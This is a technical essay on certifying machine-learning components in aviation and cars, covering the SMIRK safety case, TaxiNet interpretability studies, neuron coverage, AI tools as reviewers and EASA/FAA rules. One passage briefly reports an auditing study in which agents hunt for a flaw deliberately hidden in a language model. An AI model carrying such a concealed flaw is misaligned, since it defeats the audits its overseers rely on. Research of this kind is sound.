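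### Self-chosen slices and a self-written argument

The developers chose both the slices and the limits. They had sensible reasons for their choice of slices: known weaknesses of the technology and fairness between groups. But no slice combined clothing with distance, where the clearest problem was. A developer under commercial pressure could choose slices less honestly.

Borg and colleagues reply that others can examine the evidence because they have shared it openly. This is a good answer for SMIRK, since the published counts are enough to find the road worker. Few manufacturers are likely to publish as much, so an assessor would need the right to choose slices after seeing the data.

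The testing was also only partly independent of development. Engineers from Infotiv tested the detector, which Semcon had built with support from the research institute RISE, but three authors from Semcon and RISE made the final decision that the complete system had passed its requirements-based tests. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of who had contributed what, which makes independence harder to confirm.

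A complete safety case is also different from compliance with a standard. AMLAS is guidance and covers only the machine-learning component. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves proving them to the rest of the safety process. The SMIRK team assumed that the surrounding project fulfilled ISO 26262 and gave no assurance for third-party tools. No certification authority assessed the result. The team relied on workshops and the journal's peer review. The reviewers accepted a paper in which a limit had changed from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

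Some of the written arguments lack detail. Developers using AMLAS are supposed to explain their compromises, assumptions and uncertainties, but SMIRK's final statement for each stage is mostly a list of documents. Borg and colleagues also say that they included the requirement for images without pedestrians partly to pre-empt questions from safety assessors. An assessor who only checked that every document exists would approve this case, but one who recalculated the results, which the structure of AMLAS makes fairly easy, would send it back.

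Use of AMLAS has spread since then. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, report that developers have applied it in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and that it has informed guidance for industry and policy. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts its stages to systems that learn by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones. Researchers are also trying to automate the writing of safety cases, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites work on using GPT-4 to help generate them. As well-formed arguments become easier to produce, assessors will have more reason to spend their time on the numbers that support them.

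## Boeing's taxiing network and attempts to make networks readable

The SMIRK team could trace the missed road worker to a gap in its images but not to anything inside the network, because nobody could read the weights. Researchers may eventually find a way to read neural networks, in which case an authority could reasonably tell applicants to wait for better tools. If that turns out to be impossible, test data will always have to substitute for review. Much of the evidence on whether networks can be made readable comes from TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a camera image.

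### The network and its job

A camera on the right wing takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the line). A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

Researchers have studied several networks for this task, and a result for one may not hold for another. *Case Study*, by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, describes a network with 24 layers. Five are convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns using small groups of weights called filters. Three dense layers near the end have 100, 50 and 10 neurons, each of which receives all the outputs of the layer before. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network with about 100 layers and more than two million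 parameters. TinyNet, a much smaller research substitute, shrinks the image to 128 brightness values and has about 2,300 weights.

### Finding failures in simulation

Engineers can learn a lot about TaxiNet without looking inside it. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, connected a search tool called VerifAI to the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing gave the network to the team's Berkeley members but didn't tell them which images it had been trained on, so they couldn't know its weaknesses in advance.

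Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. In most tests, the aircraft could start up to 8 metres away but had to get within 1.5 metres in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The tool varied the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft met the requirement in 55 per cent of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9 per cent.

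Plotting the results against each condition showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where another runway crossed the first and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain because the runway is bright then. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. They simulated the same afternoon with and without shadows, and the erratic behaviour disappeared when shadows were off.

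That is stronger evidence about a cause than any of the later studies of TaxiNet's neurons provide, because the team changed one thing and watched the result. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and reran the cases that had failed. The aircraft then always met the requirement, which showed that the failures came from the network and not the controller.

The team retrained the network in three ways:

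| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 55% | 9.1% |
| **Retrained on randomly varied conditions** | 82% | 3.9% |
| **Retrained on evenly spread conditions** | 83% | 0.6% |
| **Retrained with more images from the start of the runway and the intersection** | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still strayed several metres at the intersection, and over the rest of the runway it did worse than the other two retrained versions. In a separate experiment, the team gave the network that scored 82 per cent further training with extra images of the intersection, and its score fell to 73 per cent. The engineers could find out how retraining had affected the network's behaviour elsewhere only by testing everything again, whereas a programmer who adds a special case for intersections can see that the other lines of code are unchanged.

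The new training images came from the same simulated conditions as the test runs, so the improvement doesn't show how the network would perform under a condition left out of the search. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype nobody intends to deploy.

### Rules from neuron activity

Kadron and colleagues looked inside the network with a tool called Prophecy. It records which neurons are on (above zero) and which are off for each of many images, and notes whether the output was correct, meaning within 1 metre or 5 degrees of the truth. It then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that separates the correct cases from the incorrect ones by their neurons. Each path through the tree gives a rule such as this one:

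```
IF    neurons 53, 33, 71, 64 and 67 of the first dense layer are all off
THEN  the cross-track estimate is within 1 metre of the truth
```

The tool extracted 396 rules for correct behaviour and 418 for incorrect behaviour from 13,885 images. The rule above covered 1,792 images. The team then made a heat map of the pixels that most influence the five neurons, and it highlighted the ground between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, where a person would also look. For one of the rules for incorrect behaviour, the heat map highlighted a blue line on the ground, which had probably caused the errors.

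A reviewer can read such a rule, but it isn't a low-level requirement, because it states only that the answer tends to be right when five neurons are off, not why. The evidence for it is also weaker than the total of 1,792 images implies, because the images seem to come from 62 stretches of consecutive frames. If each stretch counts as one test, even a perfect record would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent.

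The team hoped to prove the rules, but the verification tool they used didn't support the network's layers, so they checked the rules on 2,777 other images instead. The rules for correct behaviour were usually right, and the best rules for incorrect behaviour were right more than 70 per cent of the time. The argument therefore still depends on test data, which is now needed to check the rules as well as the network.

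The team could prove only a weaker kind of property for TinyNet, because nobody can write "the estimate is right" as a formula over pixels. They tried to prove that the estimated distance from the centre line stays below 10 metres, and succeeded for 33 of 111 sequences of images. This property limits only the estimate, so a network that outputs 2 metres when the aircraft is 12 metres off the line still satisfies it.

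The rules have a more practical use as a run-time guard. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used rules for incorrect behaviour to reject an image, after which the system takes another and eventually stops if the rejections continue. They sorted headings into three classes and compared the network's answers with the truth on 11,108 images:

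| | Correct headings | Wrong headings |
|---|---|---|
| **All images** | 7,775 | 3,333 |
| **Rejected by the guard** | 840 | 1,143 |
| **Accepted by the guard** | 6,935 | 2,190 |

The guard rejected about a third of the wrong headings and a ninth of the right ones, which raised accuracy among the remaining headings from 70 to 76 per cent. In a model of the whole system, this made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway. The guard is a worthwhile safety measure, but it is a poor substitute for review because it missed two-thirds of the errors.

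### Features that people can name

Researchers next tried to connect neurons to words. In feature-guided analysis, people label a few hundred images with features such as "shadow" or "centre line present", then fit a decision tree to find neuron values that predict each label. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which a feature is present if neuron 31 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94.

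The method's inventors tried it on TaxiNet with 450 labelled images, using half to find the rules and half to check them. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the results, some of which appear below. False alarms lower a rule's precision, and missing the feature lowers its recall.

| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
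| **Centre line present** | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| **Centre line absent** | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| **Shadow present** | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| **Dark skid marks** | 2 | 94% | 44% |
| **Aircraft on the centre line** | 6 | 14% | 46% |
| **No skid marks** | 2 | 0% | 0% |

All of these rules were always right on the images used to find them, even the last, which was never right on new ones. The first row is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that labelled every picture "present" would also have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of pictures with a centre line. The second row matters more for safety, because an engineer who used that rule to detect a missing centre line would miss it 88 per cent of the time.

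The inventors also found that the network made larger errors on images with shadows or dark skid marks. The shadow result agrees with the VerifAI experiment, but in that experiment Fremont and colleagues painted a tyre mark on the simulated runway and found that it made almost no difference. The two groups may have tested different versions of the network. Skid marks may also tend to appear in images that are hard for some other reason, which can't be ruled out from labels alone.

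Boeing's network is proprietary, so Formica and colleagues repeated the method on handwritten digits and on microscope images of lymphoma. Average precision rose above 99 per cent, with recall of 60 and 46 per cent respectively. These figures overstate the method's success, because for six of the ten digits the best rule begins with what appears to be the network's own final score for that digit. A reviewer cannot learn how the network recognises a 3 from a rule that labels a picture as a 3 when the score for 3 is high.

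### Tracing requirements into the network

The tracing scheme of Aravantinos and Diehl links each requirement to training images and records why developers changed the network, but it does not link requirements to neurons. Feature rules could add that link. A requirement to estimate position wherever the centre line is visible would trace to the feature "centre line present", then to the labelled images, and finally to the rule with four conditions, and a reviewer could inspect each link.

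The rule shows that certain neurons carry information about the centre line, but the rest of the network may ignore that information. To show that the output depends on it, an engineer would have to change those neurons and check whether the estimate changes.

Tracing upward, from neurons to requirements, is even harder. The three dense layers have 160 neurons, and each rule involves only a handful, so most of the neurons would trace to no requirement. Developers would remove untraced code, but they couldn't remove these neurons without damaging the network.

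Cofer goes further and calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to machine learning, because no weight or line of inference code represents a design choice that came from a particular requirement. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), NASA's Agogino, Brat and colleagues list traceability among the evidence for certification but add "where applicable". Their co-authors include Gopinath and Păsăreanu, who worked on the TaxiNet rules, so the qualification comes partly from people who know the method.

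Cofer is right about weights, but an applicant who declares the objective irrelevant still needs another way to find unintended functions.

### Coverage measures built for networks

Structural coverage serves the same purpose in testing, but *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) showed that one random input can run all of a network's code while activating fewer than a tenth of its neurons. The paper proposed neuron coverage instead, which counts a neuron as covered when its output exceeds a threshold that testers can set above zero.

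Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) adapted the Level A measure, modified condition/decision coverage, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. A neuron plays the part of the condition, which must change the outcome by itself, and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. Their sign-sign coverage counts a pair of neurons as covered if the test set contains two inputs for which:

1. the first neuron switches between on and off;
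2. every other neuron in its layer stays as it was;
3. the second neuron switches too.

The two-unit version of the braking rule, with its output counted as a neuron, is small enough to work through:

```
u1     = max(0, 2*speed - gap + 5)
u2     = max(0, 2*speed - gap - 5)
demand = 0.1*u1 - 0.1*u2
```

| Test | Gap | Closing speed | u1 | u2 | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
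| **B** | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 10 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 1 |

With a threshold of zero, test C switches on all three neurons, so it achieves full neuron coverage alone. Sign-sign coverage is measured over two pairs, u1 with the demand and u2 with the demand. Tests A and B cover the first pair, because u1 and the demand both switch on while u2 stays off. No tests can cover the second pair, because by the time u2 switches on, u1 is already on and the car is braking, so the demand stays above zero. The highest possible sign-sign coverage is therefore 50 per cent.

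If training had made both constants 10 too high, the car would start to brake 10 metres too early. Test C would still give a demand of 1 and pass, and neuron coverage would still be complete. But any two tests that cover the first pair in the faulty network must include one with u1 on and u2 off, and every such test makes the network brake when it shouldn't under the rule. Sign-sign coverage therefore guarantees that testing exposes this fault, provided somebody knows the right answer for that test.

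It is much harder to apply to TaxiNet. The dense layers and the two outputs alone contain 5,520 pairs. To cover a pair that starts in the first dense layer, a tester needs two images that switch one particular neuron and leave the other 99 unchanged. Two photographs of a taxiway will usually switch far more neurons than that, so testers have to construct images, typically by altering a real one slightly. These constructed images may never occur in service.

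Several studies have cast doubt on whether higher coverage finds more faults. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li and colleagues (2019) found no strong correlation on natural inputs between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it revealed. They argued that earlier successes came from the search for adversarial inputs (images altered on purpose to fool a network), not from coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated tests designed to raise neuron coverage. Those tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and skewed the network's outputs towards a few answers.

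These experiments remove the reason for accepting a coverage measure as a replacement for structural coverage. They don't show that every such measure is useless, because they mostly used image classifiers and counted wrong answers. An unreached line of ordinary code gives an engineer something to investigate, but a neuron that never switched on doesn't, because nobody put it there for a stated purpose. Cofer also lists coverage of the on-off patterns that imply good outputs. This would count something connected with behaviour, but the patterns come from the data too, so a condition missing from the data would have no pattern to cover.

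### Interpretability research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what calculation a network performs, which is much closer to a reviewer's task than predicting when the network will be right. One approach is to look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour by itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies this approach to several networks, including a version of TaxiNet.

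The usual method of finding a circuit removes one part of the network at a time, here a filter, by setting its output to zero. If the reduced network's output stays close to the original on some sample images, the filter is left out. Hadad and colleagues checked whether the resulting circuits still matched the full network when the images changed very slightly. For TaxiNet, only 9.5 per cent did. They then replaced the sampling with formal verification, so that a filter is left out only if the match is proved for every small change. All the circuits found this way passed. They were slightly larger, averaging 6.8 filters instead of 5.8, and finding one took three minutes instead of a hundredth of a second.

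More than nine explanations in ten broke down under changes too small to matter to a person, so the 9.5 per cent figure should worry anyone who plans to show a circuit to an assessor. The proofs fix that problem for small networks, but each circuit applies only to one batch of images and others very close to them. It also identifies which filters matter without explaining what they compute. *VeriX* (2022) has a similar scope. It marks the pixels in one image that determine the answer, and for a TaxiNet model these lie mainly on the centre line.

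Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* to address EASA's guidance. They say a full account of a deep network is currently out of reach, so they look for conditions an acceptable network must at least satisfy. Their network finds the four corners of a runway in an image. It describes each small patch of the image with 384 numbers, and the team used an algorithm to rewrite each description as a combination of at most eight patterns from a dictionary of 512.

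They then divided the patterns in the dictionary into content and style. The images came from a flight simulator and three satellite-based services, which show the same kind of scene in different styles. Patterns that appear about equally often in all four sources, such as runway edges and threshold markings, count as content. Patterns that appear mostly in one or two, such as the simulator's way of drawing grass, count as style. They argue that a trustworthy network should rely mainly on content.

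Valentin and colleagues found that content accounted for 82 per cent of their network's reliance, and 80 per cent for a second version they trained from scratch. An assessor who saw only these scores would have approved both networks, but the second had an average error of 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are statistically indistinguishable and can't explain the difference in performance.

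The method has two other weaknesses as a form of review. A misleading cue that appears in all four sources, such as a road that often runs beside a runway, would count as content. The dictionary also accounts for only just over 90 per cent of the variation, and the network uses the remainder too, so an unintended function could depend on something that no pattern captures.

The same dictionary works better as a monitor. The monitor checks for 34 of the 512 patterns to distinguish images with a runway from images without one. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 96 per cent of the time. Detecting a missing runway would help in flight, but the monitor does not detect a wrong estimate of a runway that is there.

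*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) describes a way for engineers to state their checks in words. It maps a vision network's internal values to those of a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text. The checks are statistical, so they are limited by the images they are based on, and the engineer must also trust a second network.

A patient person can read the sixteen-weight braking network, and nobody has proved a limit on the size of network a person can read. Interpretability researchers make progress by explaining part of a network, or its behaviour on some inputs, which is often enough to improve a design. But a reviewer looking for unintended functions needs an account of the whole network, because the dangerous function may be in the part left unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November,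 examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer and proposes a common framework for judging claims about their internals. An assessor would need something like that framework before accepting such claims as evidence.

No one yet knows how to review a large perception network adequately, and an applicant can't promise when that will change. Current methods for interpreting networks can still be useful in a safety case. Engineers can use them to show that a network relies on a shadow or a blue line, which is a reason to reject it, but the methods provide much weaker evidence that a network relies on nothing it shouldn't.

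### AI reviewers and the rules for tools

A different proposal is to have an AI system do the reviewing. Aviation already has rules for replacing a person with a program. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody checks its output. Its companion document DO-330 sets out what qualification involves, at five tool qualification levels (TQL) from 1, the most demanding, to 5. The level depends on the harm the tool could do and on the assurance level of the software:

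| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error** | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| **It could miss an error, and developers use its results to justify dropping some other activity too** | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **It could miss an error** | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

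A language model that reads requirements and reports ambiguities belongs in the last row if it replaces only that review. If a qualified person still reads every requirement, the model needs no qualification. If the developers also drop some of their tests because the model found no problems, it belongs in the second row.

TQL-5 is lenient for a conventional checker. The applicant writes operational requirements for what the tool must do in this project, tests that it meets them in the environment where people will use it, and controls the tool's version, but doesn't have to show how the supplier built it. TQL-4 adds requirements for the tool itself and evidence that the tool meets them.

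A language model can meet the formal parts if the applicant freezes the version, which rules out an online service that changes without notice. The operational requirement is harder to meet. An applicant can thoroughly test whether a conventional tool "reports every variable that the code reads before setting", but no complete set of test cases exists for "reports every ambiguous requirement". The applicant could plant 300 ambiguities in a document and check whether the model finds them all. By the same arithmetic as for images, a perfect result would show with 95 per cent confidence that the model misses no more than 1 per cent of ambiguities, and only of the kinds that somebody thought to plant.

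One fair argument for AI reviewers is that nobody measures the miss rate of human ones. An AI reviewer might well be better, and it doesn't tire during a long review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an early OpenAI trial, found that models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same code, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. Models have improved greatly since, so the result probably understates what they can do with code today. It supports using models alongside human reviewers, and DO-330 sets no requirements for that use.

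Using one language model alone also makes it harder to show the independence that Levels A and B require. If one copy of the model drafts a requirement and another reviews it, both may misread a phrase in the same way, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made related mistakes in separate programs.

Reviewing a trained network is a much harder job for an AI system than reviewing text. A person can check an AI system's claim that LLR-3 contradicts LLR-4 by reading the two sentences, but checking a claim that a group of TaxiNet's neurons measures the distance to the centre line takes more experiments. Anthropic tried a related task in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). Its researchers had trained a language model to have a hidden flaw, and an AI agent with interpretability tools had to find it. One agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings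 of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The researchers could score the answers because they knew about the flaw. An assessor of a real network doesn't know whether it has a fault, so if an agent finds nothing, the assessor can't tell whether the network is sound or the agent missed something.

No aviation authority appears to have announced that it has qualified an AI system to replace a human review. The first system to qualify will probably review requirements or code, where people can spot-check the results. To qualify a system that reviews weights, an applicant would have to test it on networks with known faults and then argue that those networks resemble the one that will fly.

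## The new aviation rules for machine learning

EASA and the FAA are both moving ahead without a way to read neural networks. EASA has written objectives for data and training that apply where DO-178C's design reviews don't work. The FAA decides each case with the applicant and wants measurements of the finished model. An international committee is drafting a standard for both authorities to accept, but the FAA doubts that the draft focuses on the right evidence.

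### How EASA's concept papers become binding

EASA publishes its objectives in concept papers. Issue 1 (December 2021) covered Level 1 AI, which assists a person. Issue 2 (March 2024) added Level 2, in which the system can act by itself while a person oversees it. These levels describe how much authority the AI has and are separate from DO-178C's Levels A to E. EASA says the objectives in Issue 2 are usable but not yet definitive guidance.

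The new rules become binding through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the ordinary rules don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition for small aeroplanes that requires applicants to comply with every applicable objective in Issue 1. The UK's version has the same text with a British cover page. EASA says it wrote the condition because the existing rules didn't adequately cover explainability and ethics. The condition still lists DO-178C as advisory material. EASA has also worked on special conditions for large aeroplanes, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

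Permanent rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and both supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled ones), according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

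In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the paper as proposed.

### Objectives for the data

The prefix of each objective in Issue 2 shows its topic: DA for planning, requirements and architecture; DM for data management; LM for learning management; and IMP for implementation.

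Applicants first list the conditions in which the network must work, such as altitude, weather and image brightness, and give a range for each (DA-03). They also write quality requirements for the data (DA-04). Specialists then read the conditions and ranges and check that they are correct and complete (DA-07), as in any ordinary human review.

To check that a data set is complete (DM-07), EASA suggests dividing the ranges into boxes and counting the examples in each. The runway sign requirements produce 1,296 boxes, more than half of them empty. EASA also wants data to be representative, so that each condition appears about as often as it will in service. These aims conflict, because a representative test set contains few examples of rare conditions such as snow. Applicants can add more of these examples and weight the results to compensate, but only for conditions they have listed. EASA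 accepts that nobody can list every background in an image and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

DM-07 also requires applicants to be able to trace each data set back to its sources and repeat every operation performed on it. For safety-related systems, the test set must be independent of the training data, with no data point in common. Two consecutive frames of a video are different data points, so an assessor who reads the rule literally could accept the kind of random split that inflated the test results of Daedalean's landing network.

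### Objectives for the trained network

After training, applicants run the network on the test set (LM-09) and test it against each written requirement (LM-10). They check that small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the output anywhere in the operational design domain (LM-12). They also test it in adverse conditions, on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to cause failures (LM-13).

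The test score then goes to the safety assessment, so its margin of error matters even though DO-178C itself requires no failure rate.

LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA gives a formula based on the VC dimension but concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. The formula doesn't work for one of Daedalean's landing networks, because 200,000 images are too few for a VC dimension of 2.25 million and the quantity under the square root is negative. EASA's alternative is a bound calculated from a large test set, so in practice applicants meet LM-04 with the same sample-size calculation as for any other test.

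LM-08 concerns bias and variance. In machine learning, bias usually means error that remains because a model is too simple, and variance means how much the result changes with the choice of training data. EASA suggests measuring both from the network's errors on its training data. A network that had memorised every training image would make no errors there and score zero for both, and only the tests on separate data would show that it had memorised them.

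Another objective (LM-03) requires applicants to qualify the training program if they want to rely on it as evidence. Otherwise, they must verify the network it produces. The same choice works for an ordinary code generator because people can review the code it generates, but they can only test a trained network.

### DO-178C objectives with no counterpart

The table pairs DO-178C's objectives with the closest ones in Issue 2. The match is only approximate.

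| DO-178C objective | Closest EASA objectives | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones** | Tests on the test set and against each requirement (LM-09, LM-10) | Behaviour on other inputs |
| **Low-level requirements are accurate** | The same tests, robustness tests and a checked generalisation bound (LM-13, LM-14) | Whether the network is right for the right reasons |
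| **Low-level requirements are consistent** | Stability under small changes to the input (LM-12) | Whether a stable answer is correct |
| **Low-level requirements are traceable** | Tracing data to its sources and operating conditions to the system's conditions (DM-07, DA-03) | Any link between weights and requirements |
| **Developers report derived low-level requirements** | Reporting derived requirements for data, training and implementation (DA-08, IMP-03) | What the weights do |
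| **Tests cover the low-level requirements and the code** | Tests cover the written requirements and all pairs of operating conditions (LM-16) | Functions that nobody asked for |
| **Source code is accurate, consistent and traceable** | DO-178C's own process (IMP-05) | No new gap |

EASA's learning-assurance objectives do not require developers to trace low-level requirements in either direction. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system level, as engineers do for conventional designs.

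The objective on derived requirements comes closest to covering the weights. Applicants must give safety assessors every requirement that arises during development and has no parent requirement. EASA's list of objectives that can produce such requirements includes LM-01, under which applicants describe the network's architecture, but not LM-15, under which they record the trained model. A safety assessor could therefore learn how many layers the network has but not what those layers compute.

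The coverage objective is also easy to overestimate. If a pair of operating conditions means two values, such as snow and dusk, the runway sign requirements contain 166 pairs. Each image covers 15 of them, and 25 well-chosen images are enough to cover them all. Those images could leave out snow at dusk in San Diego, because that combines three conditions. LM-16 sets no minimum number of images for each pair.

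EASA relies on these coverage checks, and on explaining the network to its developers, instead of upward tracing. If applicants still can't understand the network well enough, they have to reduce the remaining risk in the surrounding system.

Unwanted functions can also come with a trained network that developers buy or use as a starting point. EASA requires developers to analyse the network's unused functions and prepare to deactivate them (RU-03). If a detector was trained on eighty kinds of object and is used for one, developers can ignore the other seventy-nine outputs but can't switch off the weights behind them, because the output they need depends on many of the same weights.

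### Why the authorities stop at Level C

For now, EASA will not accept machine learning at Level A or B. It explains that there is little operating experience with the new objectives and that acceptable methods don't yet exist for some of the hardest ones. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only Level D.

EASA set the limit at Level C instead of Level D, so it is prepared to accept learning assurance in place of a design review for functions whose failure could have major effects. This goes further than the FAA's agreement with Collins, which concerned a Level D function.

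EASA also forbids lowering the assurance level of items within a machine-learning component. This is a problem for the runway sign team, who argued that two dissimilar Level D networks could together serve a Level C function. If EASA treated the pair as one component, each network would have to meet Level C, including the objectives that the team had tried to avoid.

The limit depends on how severe a failure would be, not on how hard the network is to verify. The same limit applies to an ACAS Xu network, which engineers can compare with every entry in its table, and to a camera network, which has no such table. EASA recognises this difference elsewhere by allowing a network that imitates a high-fidelity model to be tested entirely on data from that model. Cofer proposes approving simple networks even at Level A, which would extend this reasoning to the limit, but EASA has not yet done so.

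### The machine-learning constituent

EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, are writing the joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. Their committee has worked on machine learning since 2019.

The standard introduces a unit between the aircraft system and its software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, calls this unit a machine-learning constituent. It consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Developers assure them as a single entity. In Daedalean's landing system, for example, the constituent would probably include both networks and the software that crops and resizes the image between them. The runway database and the geometry could remain conventional software.

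A constituent can contain several pieces of hardware and software, or it can be part of a single piece, such as a small network inside a larger program. In both cases, engineers use existing system standards down to the constituent's requirements, the new standard for its data and training, and DO-178C for its software.

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, so the weights stay fixed in flight. This matters for verification because test results apply only to the weights that engineers tested. The first issue also goes no higher than Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on initial guidance for Levels A and B. Developers must assess the hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for Level A or B.

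The draft standard is more permissive than EASA for air traffic software. It allows machine learning at software assurance level 2, where level 1 is the most demanding, but EASA's 2024 paper excludes both levels. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still have an application that EASA would not accept.

### Checking that the deployed model is the trained one

Before DO-178C applies, engineers have to show that converting the network for the aircraft's hardware has preserved its performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot show this for each item separately. Suppose one program supplies pixel brightness on a scale of 0 to 255, but the network is designed for values from 0 to 1. The program and the network could each meet their own requirements, and the error would appear only when they ran together.

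The braking network shows how much rounding can matter. Suppose engineers save memory by rounding every weight to the nearest 1/256, and accept any output within 0.05 of the original:

| Gap | Closing speed | Original demand | Demand after rounding | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30 m** | 15 m/s | 0.50 | 0.54 | Yes |
| **100 m** | 15 m/s | 0 | 0.07 | No |

No weight has changed by more than 1/512, but the car now brakes slightly when it has 100 metres to spare. An engineer who compared the two versions only at 30 metres would miss the fault. EASA has a similar objective (IMP-06) and requires applicants to set the tolerances in advance. It expects them to need specialised methods such as formal verification, but also mentions running both versions on the same test set.

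This is one of the strongest parts of the new framework because the original network supplies the expected outputs, as in the back-to-back testing that Dmitriev and colleagues suggested. For small networks, engineers can also try to prove that the difference in outputs never exceeds the tolerance.

DO-178C then applies unchanged. Programmers implement the trained model's description, and reviewers can trace the 0.70 in the code to the 0.70 in the description, but no further. The committee acknowledges in its presentation that a design made by a machine is not directly traceable to functional needs. The runway sign team's scheme had the same gap. The joint standard doesn't close this gap, but it adds objectives for the data and training.

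The presentation also states that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors. These statements can both be true only if "correct" means that the software meets requirements that allow some errors. A detector that misses 5 per cent of signs may then count as correct, which is very different from what a DO-178C reviewer means by an accurate design.

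### The standard is still a draft

The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June, but it missed the June date. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in autumn 2026, with a new target of 31 December. Neither SAE nor EUROCAE appears to have announced publication by early December.

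The supporting documents will take longer. EUROCAE plans to publish background information, worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027. Until then, the first applicants will have to interpret the objectives with little official help. The delay also affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its rulemaking.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA met with industry in 2022 and 2023, and in 2024 it published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which contains no detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA will use existing rules unless they are clearly insufficient, begin with low-risk functions and treat frozen models separately from those that keep learning. It wants to gain early experience in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Responsibility stays with the designers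 and developers.

When existing rules aren't enough, the FAA uses an issue paper, as it did for the cruise-level adviser. This lets the agency fit the required evidence to a real product, but each new applicant has to negotiate those requirements.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements for each system. Applicants must then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The examples come from systems discussed earlier.

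| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data used for modelling | ACAS Xu's single large network gave a different advisory from its table at about 2 per cent of stored points |
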